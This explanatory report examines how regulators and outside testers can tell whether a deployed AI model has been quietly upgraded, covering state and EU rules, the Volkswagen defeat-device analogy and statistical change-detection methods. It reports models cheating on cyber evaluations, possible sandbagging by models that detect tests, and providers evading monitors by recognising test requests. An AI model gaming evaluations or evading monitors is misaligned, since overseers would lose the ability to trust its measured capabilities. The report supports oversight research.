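According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal standard. The state opened its registration portal in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit a week later (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts in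 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger after release | Grounds to believe the justification for the risks is "materially undermined"; also every six months for the most capable models | Deploying a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model | Same as California |
| Who decides first | The developer | The developer; large ones must publish how they decide | Same as California, but a state office can add rules |
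| Deadline | Before release for a deliberate change; AI Office gets access within five business days of internal approval | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Commission can fine under the Act; Code is voluntary | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

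In both states, these fines apply only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A capability gain alone doesn't trigger these reporting duties, because something must have gone wrong first. For most types of incident, someone must already have been hurt or a catastrophic risk must have caused harm.

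### The argument against self-classification

Critics of these arrangements can argue as follows:

1. The developer decides how to classify each update.
2. The developer's duties depend on that classification.
3. The duties are costly, so the developer has a reason to classify updates as minor.
4. Outsiders cannot check the classification.
5. Therefore, some capability-enhancing updates will go out as maintenance, and nobody outside will know.

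Developers classify their own updates, but within limits. The EU Code names post-training, tools and computation as possible grounds for a new report, so a developer would need a good reason to ignore all three. Large developers in California must publish their criteria before applying them. Developers still decide how precise to make the criteria and apply them to each update themselves, and a framework that promises a new report after "significant changes" commits them to very little.

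Some duties do not depend on how an update is classified. California and New York require large developers to review their frameworks every year and to submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. The EU also requires a report every six months, but this fixed schedule does not guarantee a report, because the developer can skip it by judging that its own model has not changed or is similarly safe.

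The third premise, about incentives, is the weakest for most updates. Companies compete on capability and usually advertise their gains, as DeepSeek did with R1-0528 even though it called the update minor. Reporting can also take little extra work. In California and New York, a developer can meet the duty with a system card it was going to publish anyway.

Developers may advertise one capability gain and leave out another. If an update makes a model better at both writing and attacking software, the company can advertise the improvement in coding on its website without ever measuring the model's ability to carry out attacks.

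Outsiders can do some checking, at least in Europe. Under the Code, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, they don't have to give this access for a risk on which they have classified the model as similarly safe or safer, so evaluators could lose access because of a classification they doubt.

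Employees are another check. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the Attorney General and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A post-training engineer might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

Both state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's management of it and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so they treat a mistaken label differently from a knowingly false one. Calling a large gain in hacking ability a "bug fix" might break the ban if the Attorney General could show that the developer knew the label was false, but using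 the same label for a large gain in spreadsheet work would not. National Law Review advises companies to keep their evaluations, approvals and support for public statements, which are records a prosecutor would want.

The argument therefore shows a weakness that matters when a developer has more to lose from the assessment than to gain from the publicity. It does not show that developers generally mislabel updates.

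### When the incentive reverses

A developer is most likely to prefer a low classification when its model is close to a risk threshold. The Code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers based on capability and to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. For a model just below a tier, a small gain in capability could lead to new security measures, restricted access or a delay. The developer would then have a reason to treat the gain as measurement noise, and in a borderline case its staff might sincerely believe that it was.

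A pause on new capabilities would have a similar effect. If developers agreed not to release stronger models but could still ship maintenance updates, they could ship an improvement only by labelling it maintenance. Arms-control treaties that limit new weapons but permit upkeep have the same problem.

The size of the fines affects how strong the temptation is. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $500 million, roughly the level at which California's fines begin, and an update would raise that revenue by 5%. If its own framework required four weeks of testing before release, waiting would cost

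$500 million × 0.05 × 28/365 ≈ $1.9 million.

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Skipping the tests would save more than that, even if the Attorney General were certain to find out. In the EU, the maximum for a company of this size is about €15 million. Treating a euro as a dollar, a developer that skipped the tests would lose money on average if the chance of the full fine were above about 13%. These figures are illustrative and leave out damaged trust, lawsuits and the possibility of several violations at once. But California's cap doesn't grow with the company, while the cost of waiting rises with revenue.

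### Volkswagen's software update

No AI developer is known to have hidden a gain in this way, but Volkswagen did something close to it. It sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. The company admitted this in the Statement of Facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice.

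In 2012, exhaust hardware began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system over time. They decided to have the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognised a test. To recognise tests more reliably, they activated a function that checked the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody turns the wheel while a car is on test rollers.

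Some employees were uneasy about extending the concealed software and asked a senior manager to decide. He authorised the function in about April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars, and later added it to cars already on the road through software updates during maintenance. Employees told regulators and customers that the 2014 update was intended to improve the cars, although they knew it also made the software better at recognising tests.

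The description was partly true because the update addressed a hardware fault. A regulator who asked only whether the update fixed something would have received an honest "yes". To uncover the deception, the regulator would have had to ask what else the update changed and test the answer. An update that repairs a parser presents the same difficulty.

Researchers at West Virginia University had meanwhile measured emissions on the road instead of in a laboratory. Two of the three cars they tested emitted up to about 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen gave regulators misleading explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee, against instructions, told California officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

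The comparison with AI has limits. Volkswagen's engineers built the software to deceive, and the company could not legally have sold the cars without passing the tests. An AI developer in ordinary competition has no comparable need to hide what its model can do. The Volkswagen case is more relevant to a developer whose product would fail an assessment, especially as AI models may be able to recognise when they are being tested. The Code treats deliberate underperformance by a model that detects an evaluation as a form of deception that evaluators should guard against.

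### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall would replace "material change" with triggers that depend on what a system does and which parts of it have changed:

- A capability trigger applies when an update raises benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly changes how often the model refuses a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a dangerous capability that was absent before. The developer must then carry out a full re-evaluation.
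- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold. The developer must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the developer changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, a routing rule, a tool or the reasoning budget. The developer must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

This proposal handles maintenance labels better than the existing laws do, because calling an update a "bug fix" doesn't affect any of the triggers. The component trigger requires the least judgement, since an investigator could check internal records to see whether a company had replaced its system prompt.

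The capability trigger is less settled, because Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and don't try to calibrate them. They also let a change in refusals set off the trigger, so an update that added no skill could lead to a full re-evaluation. A regulator would want the report to make clear whether the model's skill had changed or only its willingness to respond.

Another gap is that the component list covers the software around the model but not the weights. A developer could release a newly trained snapshot without a log entry if the change stayed below the capability and drift thresholds. Adding the weights to the list would close this gap with little effort, since the developer knows whenever it has replaced them.

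If developers know which benchmarks and prompts the triggers use, they can train their models to stay within the limits on those tests while changing in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that neither would eliminate the problem. If the developer runs the tests, it no longer chooses the label, but it still produces the measurement the label depends on.

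The proposal therefore includes a legal safe harbour for outsiders who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. The safe harbour would help address the terms of service that now restrict such testing. Without it, the triggers would rely almost entirely on the companies they are meant to constrain.

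### Proportional tiers

The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes matching scrutiny to the type of update. Updates that expand capabilities, add new features or extend a model to new platforms would get comprehensive risk assessments. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none. Regulators would encourage safety improvements.

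This approach would make most updates easy to sort and let companies plan around the rules. The Future Society also argued that predictable updates would help adoption, because businesses that build on a model need to know that it will not change without warning. It saw a precedent in the Code's concept of "safely derived models", which let developers avoid starting an assessment from scratch when a new model was no more capable and no less safe than its parent.

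However, the tiers have a serious flaw as a way to detect mislabelled updates, because "minor performance improvement" is itself a maintenance label that the developer would have to apply before anybody had measured the improvement. The organisation recognises that updates could "sneak in significant capability jumps" and recommends clear thresholds, standard documentation and continued monitoring. With those additions, the scheme would depend on measurement, much as the trigger proposal does.

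The tiers could also require a lot of assessments. The Future Society thought 61.1% of updates could raise systemic risk. If that share of the 143 changelogs had needed an assessment, five developers would have faced about 87 assessments in 16 months, or slightly more than one each per month. At 20 business days per assessment, each developer would have been doing one almost continuously. This is a rough upper estimate, since a developer could assess several updates together and some would need less work. But giving a new iPhone app the same scrutiny as a stronger model would probably waste some of that effort.

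### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices whose software keeps changing. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan when it applies for approval of a device. The plan contains a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one.

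A plan for a language model might allow the developer to repair parsers, lower the precision of the weights and retrain refusals. The protocol would require the developer to compare each new version with the last fully assessed one on hacking and biology tasks, using the same elicitation methods. An update that improved performance by more than the agreed margin would fall outside the plan, whatever the developer called it. The developer would have to define "maintenance" before it had a particular update to defend.

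The EU's AI Act applies a related idea to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment or medicine. A change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the initial assessment. This rule would suit models whose weights change during use, but it does not cover general-purpose models as such.

Advance approval has major drawbacks. It needs a regulator with the authority and expertise to approve models, whereas the state laws mainly require developers to publish information. It also works best for a product with a narrow purpose. A manufacturer can specify how accurately a device should detect a tumour, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything that further training might improve. The plan would have to limit measured gains on selected dangerous tasks, and it could miss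 other gains. A regulator might also approve a plan so broad that it covered most upgrades.

### Reporting burdens and urgent patches

AI companies generally favour lighter rules. On a page about its compliance with SB 53, Anthropic argues for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as good practice develops and apply only to the largest developers. But it accepts that developers should update their system cards when they substantially modify a model, and that lying about compliance with a safety framework should be illegal. Anthropic has the resources to handle paperwork more easily than a small competitor could, so its support for exempting small developers is not simply self-interest.

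There is a good practical case against frequent reports. According to The Future Society, leading providers released only a handful of new foundation models in 2024 but updated them hundreds of times. A regulator that received a full report on every update would struggle to find the few that mattered. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models instead of only the most advanced. Detailed reports can also reveal trade secrets, although all of these regimes allow some confidentiality or redaction.

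These objections apply much more to full assessments than to short notices. A log entry that gives the date, the component and the reason for a change takes little time to write, and software can produce much of it. After a suspicious jump in capability, an auditor could look back through the log, and the regulator would not have to read every entry when it arrives.

Notification duties are harder to apply to urgent patches. If attackers find a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs to respond within hours, and a detailed public notice could help other attackers before the fix reaches everyone. A rule that made OpenAI wait 20 business days before changing GPT-4o's system prompt would have left millions of people with the sycophantic version during that time.

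Existing laws mostly avoid this conflict. California and New York impose no waiting period, and they let developers redact information to protect cybersecurity. Under the EU Code, a patch that only strengthens a filter should not undermine the case for the model's safety, so it would not trigger a full assessment. Reverting to a version that evaluators have already assessed should not trigger one either.

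The problem arises when an urgent patch also changes something else. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes generally lets manufacturers skip a new application when a change solely strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device, or when it solely returns the device to its cleared specification. Volkswagen's update would not have qualified under a similar rule because it both repaired hardware failures and improved the concealed software, but only someone who knew about the second change could have objected.

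Releasing patches quickly also carries risks. The Future Society points to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers. An exemption for security patches should therefore postpone the assessment, not cancel it. The developer could release the patch immediately, log it privately with the regulator, and compare the new version with the last assessed one within, say, ten business days. If the comparison showed a capability gain above the margin, the developer would have to complete a full assessment or withdraw the part of the patch that caused the gain. Letting the developer act quickly means that some users would have access to the stronger system in the meantime.

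## Detecting from outside that a model has changed

Outsiders who doubt a maintenance label can first check whether the served model has changed at all. This is called change detection, and it doesn't require the developer's cooperation. Outsiders send the same requests at different times and test whether the answers still follow the same distribution.

Change detection is a form of hypothesis testing. The tester collects one sample of outputs at the start and another later. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, meaning that nothing has changed. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and raises an alarm.

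The tester can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the test rejects the null hypothesis although nothing has changed, and a miss occurs when the test doesn't detect a real change. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. To reduce both, the tester has to collect more data or measure something more informative.

### Early methods

The best-known early study is the 2023 comparison of GPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that, besides the changes in code, they found large differences in how the models handled mathematics and sensitive questions. But Chen, Zaharia and Zou already knew they were comparing two versions, so they didn't have to detect a hidden change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project, DailyBench, which ran a benchmark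 on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Model equality testing, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published in 2025, compares a sample of whole answers from an API with a sample from a reference copy of the model. It checks whether answers within each sample resemble one another more than they resemble answers in the other sample. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one provider's service for one model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that 11 of the 31 gave outputs statistically incompatible with Meta's published weights. The method uses a lot of text, so repeating it every hour is expensive.

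### Why identical requests get different answers

A tester can't simply send the same prompt twice and check whether the answers match, because an unchanged model gives varying answers. Part of the variation is deliberate. The model assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

It then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature the probabilities are more even, and near zero the model almost always picks the token with the highest score.

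The scores themselves also fluctuate, though not by design. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round after each addition, the order affects the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A model performs billions of such operations for each token. The provider may also send successive requests to different kinds of hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around steady averages.

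### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return log probabilities along with the text. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token, and the APIs that support this usually list the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. One request then yields several precise numbers, where a text-only API yields a single token. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers as follows:

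1. Send the prompt "x", request one token of output and record the log probabilities. Repeat this N times, with N = 10 in their main experiments.
2. Do the same again later.
3. For every token that appears in either sample, calculate its average log probability in each sample. If a response leaves a token out of its list, use the lowest value in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
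4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens.

If aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, the result is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The tester runs a permutation test to find out whether S is larger than chance would explain. The tester pools all 2N responses, divides them at random into two groups of N, recalculates S, and repeats the random division many times. If the model hasn't changed, the original division into "earlier" and "later" responses is no different from a random one, so the original S should be typical of the recalculated values. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an S at least as large as the original.

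Suppose the model returns only two tokens, whose averages move from −0.20 to −0.35 and from −1.80 to −1.50. The differences are 0.15 and 0.30, so S = 0.225. If 3 of 10,000 shuffles produce a value of at least 0.225, the p-value is 0.0003.

A meaningless prompt can reveal a change in, say, a model's medical knowledge because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts the probabilities even for unrelated prompts. Longer prompts helped very little, and detection performance differed by only about one percentage point between the shortest prompt and one of 33 tokens.

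### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change each method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 290 copies in total. They fine-tuned some copies on 1 to 512 conversations. In others, they deleted a share of the weights or added random noise to the weights.

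They compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
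| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. The prices are based on GPT-4.1's rates and appear to cover sending each prompt once an hour, with each test reusing answers from recent hours. Ten fresh samples every hour would cost ten times as much, which is still less than $2 a year for log-probability tracking.

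Log-probability tracking was also much better at detecting some kinds of small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of the weights, while the algebra questions required a deletion of about 6% and model equality testing required a deletion of half.

All five models are far smaller than the ones that safety institutes worry about, and the benchmark ran on the researchers' own machines with simulated traffic. A commercial service is likely to be noisier. But a real upgrade normally involves much more training than 512 conversations, so it should be easier to detect. A very sensitive test may be less useful for finding upgrades than it sounds, because it will also react to many changes that don't matter.

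### False alarms over a year of testing

Testing once an hour means 24 × 365 = 8,760 tests a year. With the 5% threshold common in scientific papers, a tester should expect

8,760 × 0.05 = 438

false alarms a year from an endpoint that never changes. Across 189 endpoints this would be about 83,000. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the expected number falls to 0.88 per endpoint, or about one a year.

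Such a strict threshold makes misses more likely. The AUC is a poor guide to how much more likely, because it averages over all thresholds. Two methods with the same AUC can catch very different shares of real changes at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The permutation test also needs well over 10,000 shuffles to estimate a p-value that small.

Testing again after each alarm is often a better solution, because a real change usually lasts longer than a chance fluctuation. If every alarm at the 5% level leads to a second test on fresh data, and the two tests are independent, chance alone produces two alarms in a row in only 0.25% of hours. That is about 22 a year, and requiring a third alarm reduces the number to about one. The tests may not be fully independent, however, since a busy server can distort results for several hours in a row.

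### The 189-endpoint study

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers. They sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses.

For each endpoint, they compared 24 consecutive hourly responses with the next 24. They counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0, and didn't use the p-value to raise alarms. A shift of 1 in a log probability means the probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule detects only large changes. It would have missed many of the subtle changes that the method detected on TinyChange.

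Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of these may be a single event, because they appeared on the free and paid versions of the same model. They tracked the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If real changes happen about that often, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce roughly one false alarm for every real change.

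The researchers found 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, and 34 in 31.5 at the other seven providers. Most of those seven are hosting companies that serve other developers' open-weight models. They have plenty of reason to adjust how they run a model but little to retrain it, so many of the 34 changes were probably to precision, software or hardware. This is a guess, because no provider has explained any of the changes. In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some providers about changes they had suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

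The study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is good evidence that their answers to "x" didn't shift sharply during the study, but it doesn't rule out smaller or later changes.

Facchini's study suggests that one OpenAI model did change over a longer period. Facchini asked gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated snapshot, to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. He made 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them with identical prompts in September 2026. The nine measured effects had changed as a group (p = 0.005). For example, the model's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A third round five weeks later showed no detectable difference from the second.

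The result is only suggestive. None of the nine effects had clearly changed on its own under the study's strictest test. The data from the 2025 round also don't include the model name the API returned, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the weights or the system around them changed.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Most APIs return only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a cheap way to monitor these too, using prompts they call border inputs.

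At a temperature near zero, a model almost always gives the token with the highest score. For most prompts one token is clearly ahead, so a small change to the weights makes no difference to the output. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for first place. If two tokens' scores differ by d, and no other token comes close, the leading token has probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

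When d = 0, each token appears half the time. Suppose an update raises d to 0.01. At T = 1, the leading token's share rises to only 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of samples to detect the difference reliably. At T = 0.001, its share rises to 99.995%, and a handful of samples is enough.

Rounding and fluctuations on busy servers make exact ties fairly common, although they should be extremely rare. To find them, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. In the main configuration, the tester chooses five border inputs and records 50 answers to each. Each later check takes three new answers per prompt and measures how far their frequencies have moved from the original frequencies.

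Several prompts are necessary because three answers from one prompt are too few to be reliable. If two tokens are still tied, all three answers will be the same token a quarter of the time, which looks just like a change. This will happen on all five prompts at once in only about one in a thousand checks.

The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on TinyChange, this time with nine models, for $2.20 a year. An adapted form of model equality testing reached 0.61 for about the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

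Chauvin and colleagues also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters, on 29 January 2026. Two more changes affected a DeepSeek model that Together had redirected a few days earlier. They may have had a similar cause, but those endpoints belonged to other companies.

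The Together case is the closest any of these studies comes to detecting an upgrade released under an unchanged model name. The researchers could confirm the change because Together had disclosed it.

### Tests for substituted models

Customers often reach a model through a reseller, which could save money by serving a cheaper model under the same name. Several tests from 2026 are designed to detect this substitution. They compare an endpoint with a trusted reference, so a tester could also use them to compare a model with an earlier version.

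Bruckner asks models in four languages to name random things, such as a number, colour, animal or city. Models don't answer randomly, and the answers they give most often differ from model to model, so the test compares how often each answer appears. Across 165 models, it had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly rejected 7.3% of endpoints serving the claimed model and wrongly accepted 7.3% of those serving a different one. The test is useful for a single check, but its error rate is much too high for hourly monitoring.

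Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a similar idea with five questions. They first collect 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own. To audit a suspect endpoint, they collect 50 answers to each question from it, 250 in all. For each question, they calculate a p-value with a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both endpoints were the same. Some questions may fail to separate a particular pair of models, so they combine the five p-values in a way that lets one very small value dominate.

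The audit was tested on all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models studied in most detail, it gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

The test also reacts to changes in settings. When Miao and colleagues kept the same DeepSeek model but added a system prompt, such as one asking for direct or lower-case answers, at least 99% of audits raised an alarm. Minor changes to Claude Sonnet 5.5's settings raised alarms less often, but still in up to 31% of audits.

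Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for such differences. Their company, TokenRhythm, developed the test for resellers that swap only a fraction of the answers. The tester must have the claimed model's weights and run the model locally to calculate how surprising each answer is. For each answer the test computes

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here s is the surprise at each token, H and σ² are its mean and variance under the claimed model, and the sums run over all the tokens in the answer. The test then chooses the single temperature that brings the z values for the whole batch as close to zero as possible. This corrects for most harmless differences in settings, because they tend to affect every answer. A substitute model still leaves a few answers with unusually high z values, so the test counts those above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than harmless differences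 in settings would produce.

The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers had classified as honest. How well the test caught substitutes depended on how closely they were related to the claimed model. The table gives the share of 200-request audits that caught a reseller swapping 10% of the answers while claiming to serve Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
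|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous release was the hardest to catch, and an update usually replaces a model with a closely related one. A developer would normally replace all of the model's answers rather than a tenth of them, which should make the change easier to detect. But the last figure in the table was still only 7% when the reseller swapped a quarter of the answers. The method also doesn't work for closed models, because outsiders don't have the weights.

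When developers update their own models, testers have no second, trusted endpoint for comparison, so they would have to use answers they had saved earlier. An institute that evaluates a model before release could record the model's answers to a few hundred simple questions and repeat the questions after launch, at very little cost. A mismatch would be a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, though a new system prompt might be the cause. A match would be statistical evidence that the evaluated model is the one in service, but proof would need the provider's cooperation.

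### Endpoints that are hard to monitor

Log-probability tracking works only where the provider returns log probabilities. Of 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also withdraw the access that monitoring depends on. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there, though not on OpenAI's own API. OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason for the change.

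The newest models are often the hardest to test. Border inputs depend on a very low temperature, and Facchini reports that Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't let users set one. Many models also reason before they answer, and if the API hides that reasoning, the tester can't see the first token the model produced. Chauvin and colleagues had to drop two endpoints because of this, and Bruckner excluded models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off.

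Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) is harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning. It trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights alone. At the same number of training steps, it changes the model far less than ordinary fine-tuning does, and every method in the TinyChange comparison had trouble detecting it. A small change to the weights could still produce a useful gain in one skill.

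A provider that wanted to hide an update could try to recognise monitoring requests and treat them differently. Testers can make this harder by varying their questions and using ones that ordinary users might ask. The provider would also risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and being discovered would probably damage it more than the update itself would have. None of the studies tested a provider that was trying to evade detection, so their error rates may not hold for one that does.

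Monitoring an API also reveals little about other products. The altered system prompts that caused Grok's scandals in 2025 were in the version on X, so testing xAI's API might not have detected them.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm doesn't identify the kind of change, because new weights, lower precision, a different system prompt and new graphics chips can all shift the outputs. On one endpoint run by the hosting company Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Infrastructure faults can also look like updates. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving systems degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. A sensitive monitor might have caught the bugs but could not have distinguished them from a new version.

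The size of a detected change doesn't measure capability either. In TinyChange, adding enough noise to ruin a model shifts its outputs by a very large amount, while careful training on one dangerous skill might shift them only a little. A tester who wants to know whether the model has become more capable still has to run capability tests.

Some capability gains may not trigger an alarm. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. A provider could make the same improvement to a product without changing the first token of the answer to "x", because a one-message conversation has no earlier reasoning to preserve. New tools and longer time limits could go undetected in the same way.

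An alarm shows roughly when a model changed, which is hard to learn otherwise. With hourly monitoring, a tester can often date the change to within a day or so. Users can compare that date with the developer's changelog, and a regulator with the power to demand records can ask what the company deployed around then.

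## Testing whether capability has risen

A change alarm shows when a model changed, but not whether the update made it more capable. To find that out, a tester has to measure and compare the best performance that the old and new versions can reach.

### A before-and-after test

A sound comparison could run as follows:

1. Preserve the baseline, meaning the last fully assessed version with its system prompt, tools and settings.
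2. Write private tasks that neither version can have seen in training, and divide them into a small development set and a larger test set.
3. Give both versions the same tools, the same limits on tokens and time, and the same number of attempts.
4. Spend equal effort on eliciting each version, using only the development set.
5. Run both versions on the test set over the same days and in mixed order.
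6. Remove the version names before anybody scores the answers.
7. Compare the results task by task, with a margin and a method of analysis fixed in advance.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, already tests new models in a similar way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a development set, then run the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the work takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check the results.

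Testers choose prompts on a separate development set so that chance doesn't inflate the test score. If they tried twenty prompts on the test set and reported the best result, part of that result would be due to chance, and the score would be inflated more for whichever version was tried with more prompts.

Testing both versions with equal effort may require different prompts for each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests, and found that questions which drew strong performance from one model could leave another doing little better than chance. The same problem applies to testing other capabilities. A prompt that engineers have tuned for a year on the old version will probably understate the new version's capability.

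Running the test items in mixed order helps distinguish differences between items from changes in the service during the test. Facchini's audit of investment decisions found that a GPT-4.1 snapshot had shifted within a year. He later ran six startup pitches in the same sequence for every model, so he couldn't separate the effect of a pitch from any change that occurred while the test was running.

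Blind scoring matters most where people judge the answers, as with laboratory protocols, because a scorer who knows which answer came from the updated model may look harder for improvement, or for the lack of it. Somebody also has to read how the model reached its answers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat. An update that made a model better at finding loopholes in a test would raise its raw score, so the tester has to find and rescore such runs for both versions.

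### Retired baselines and expired evidence

Testers need the old version itself, not just its archived scores, because they keep changing their tasks, prompts and scoring rules. If old tasks leak and testers write new ones, they can only find out how the old version does on the new tasks by running it.

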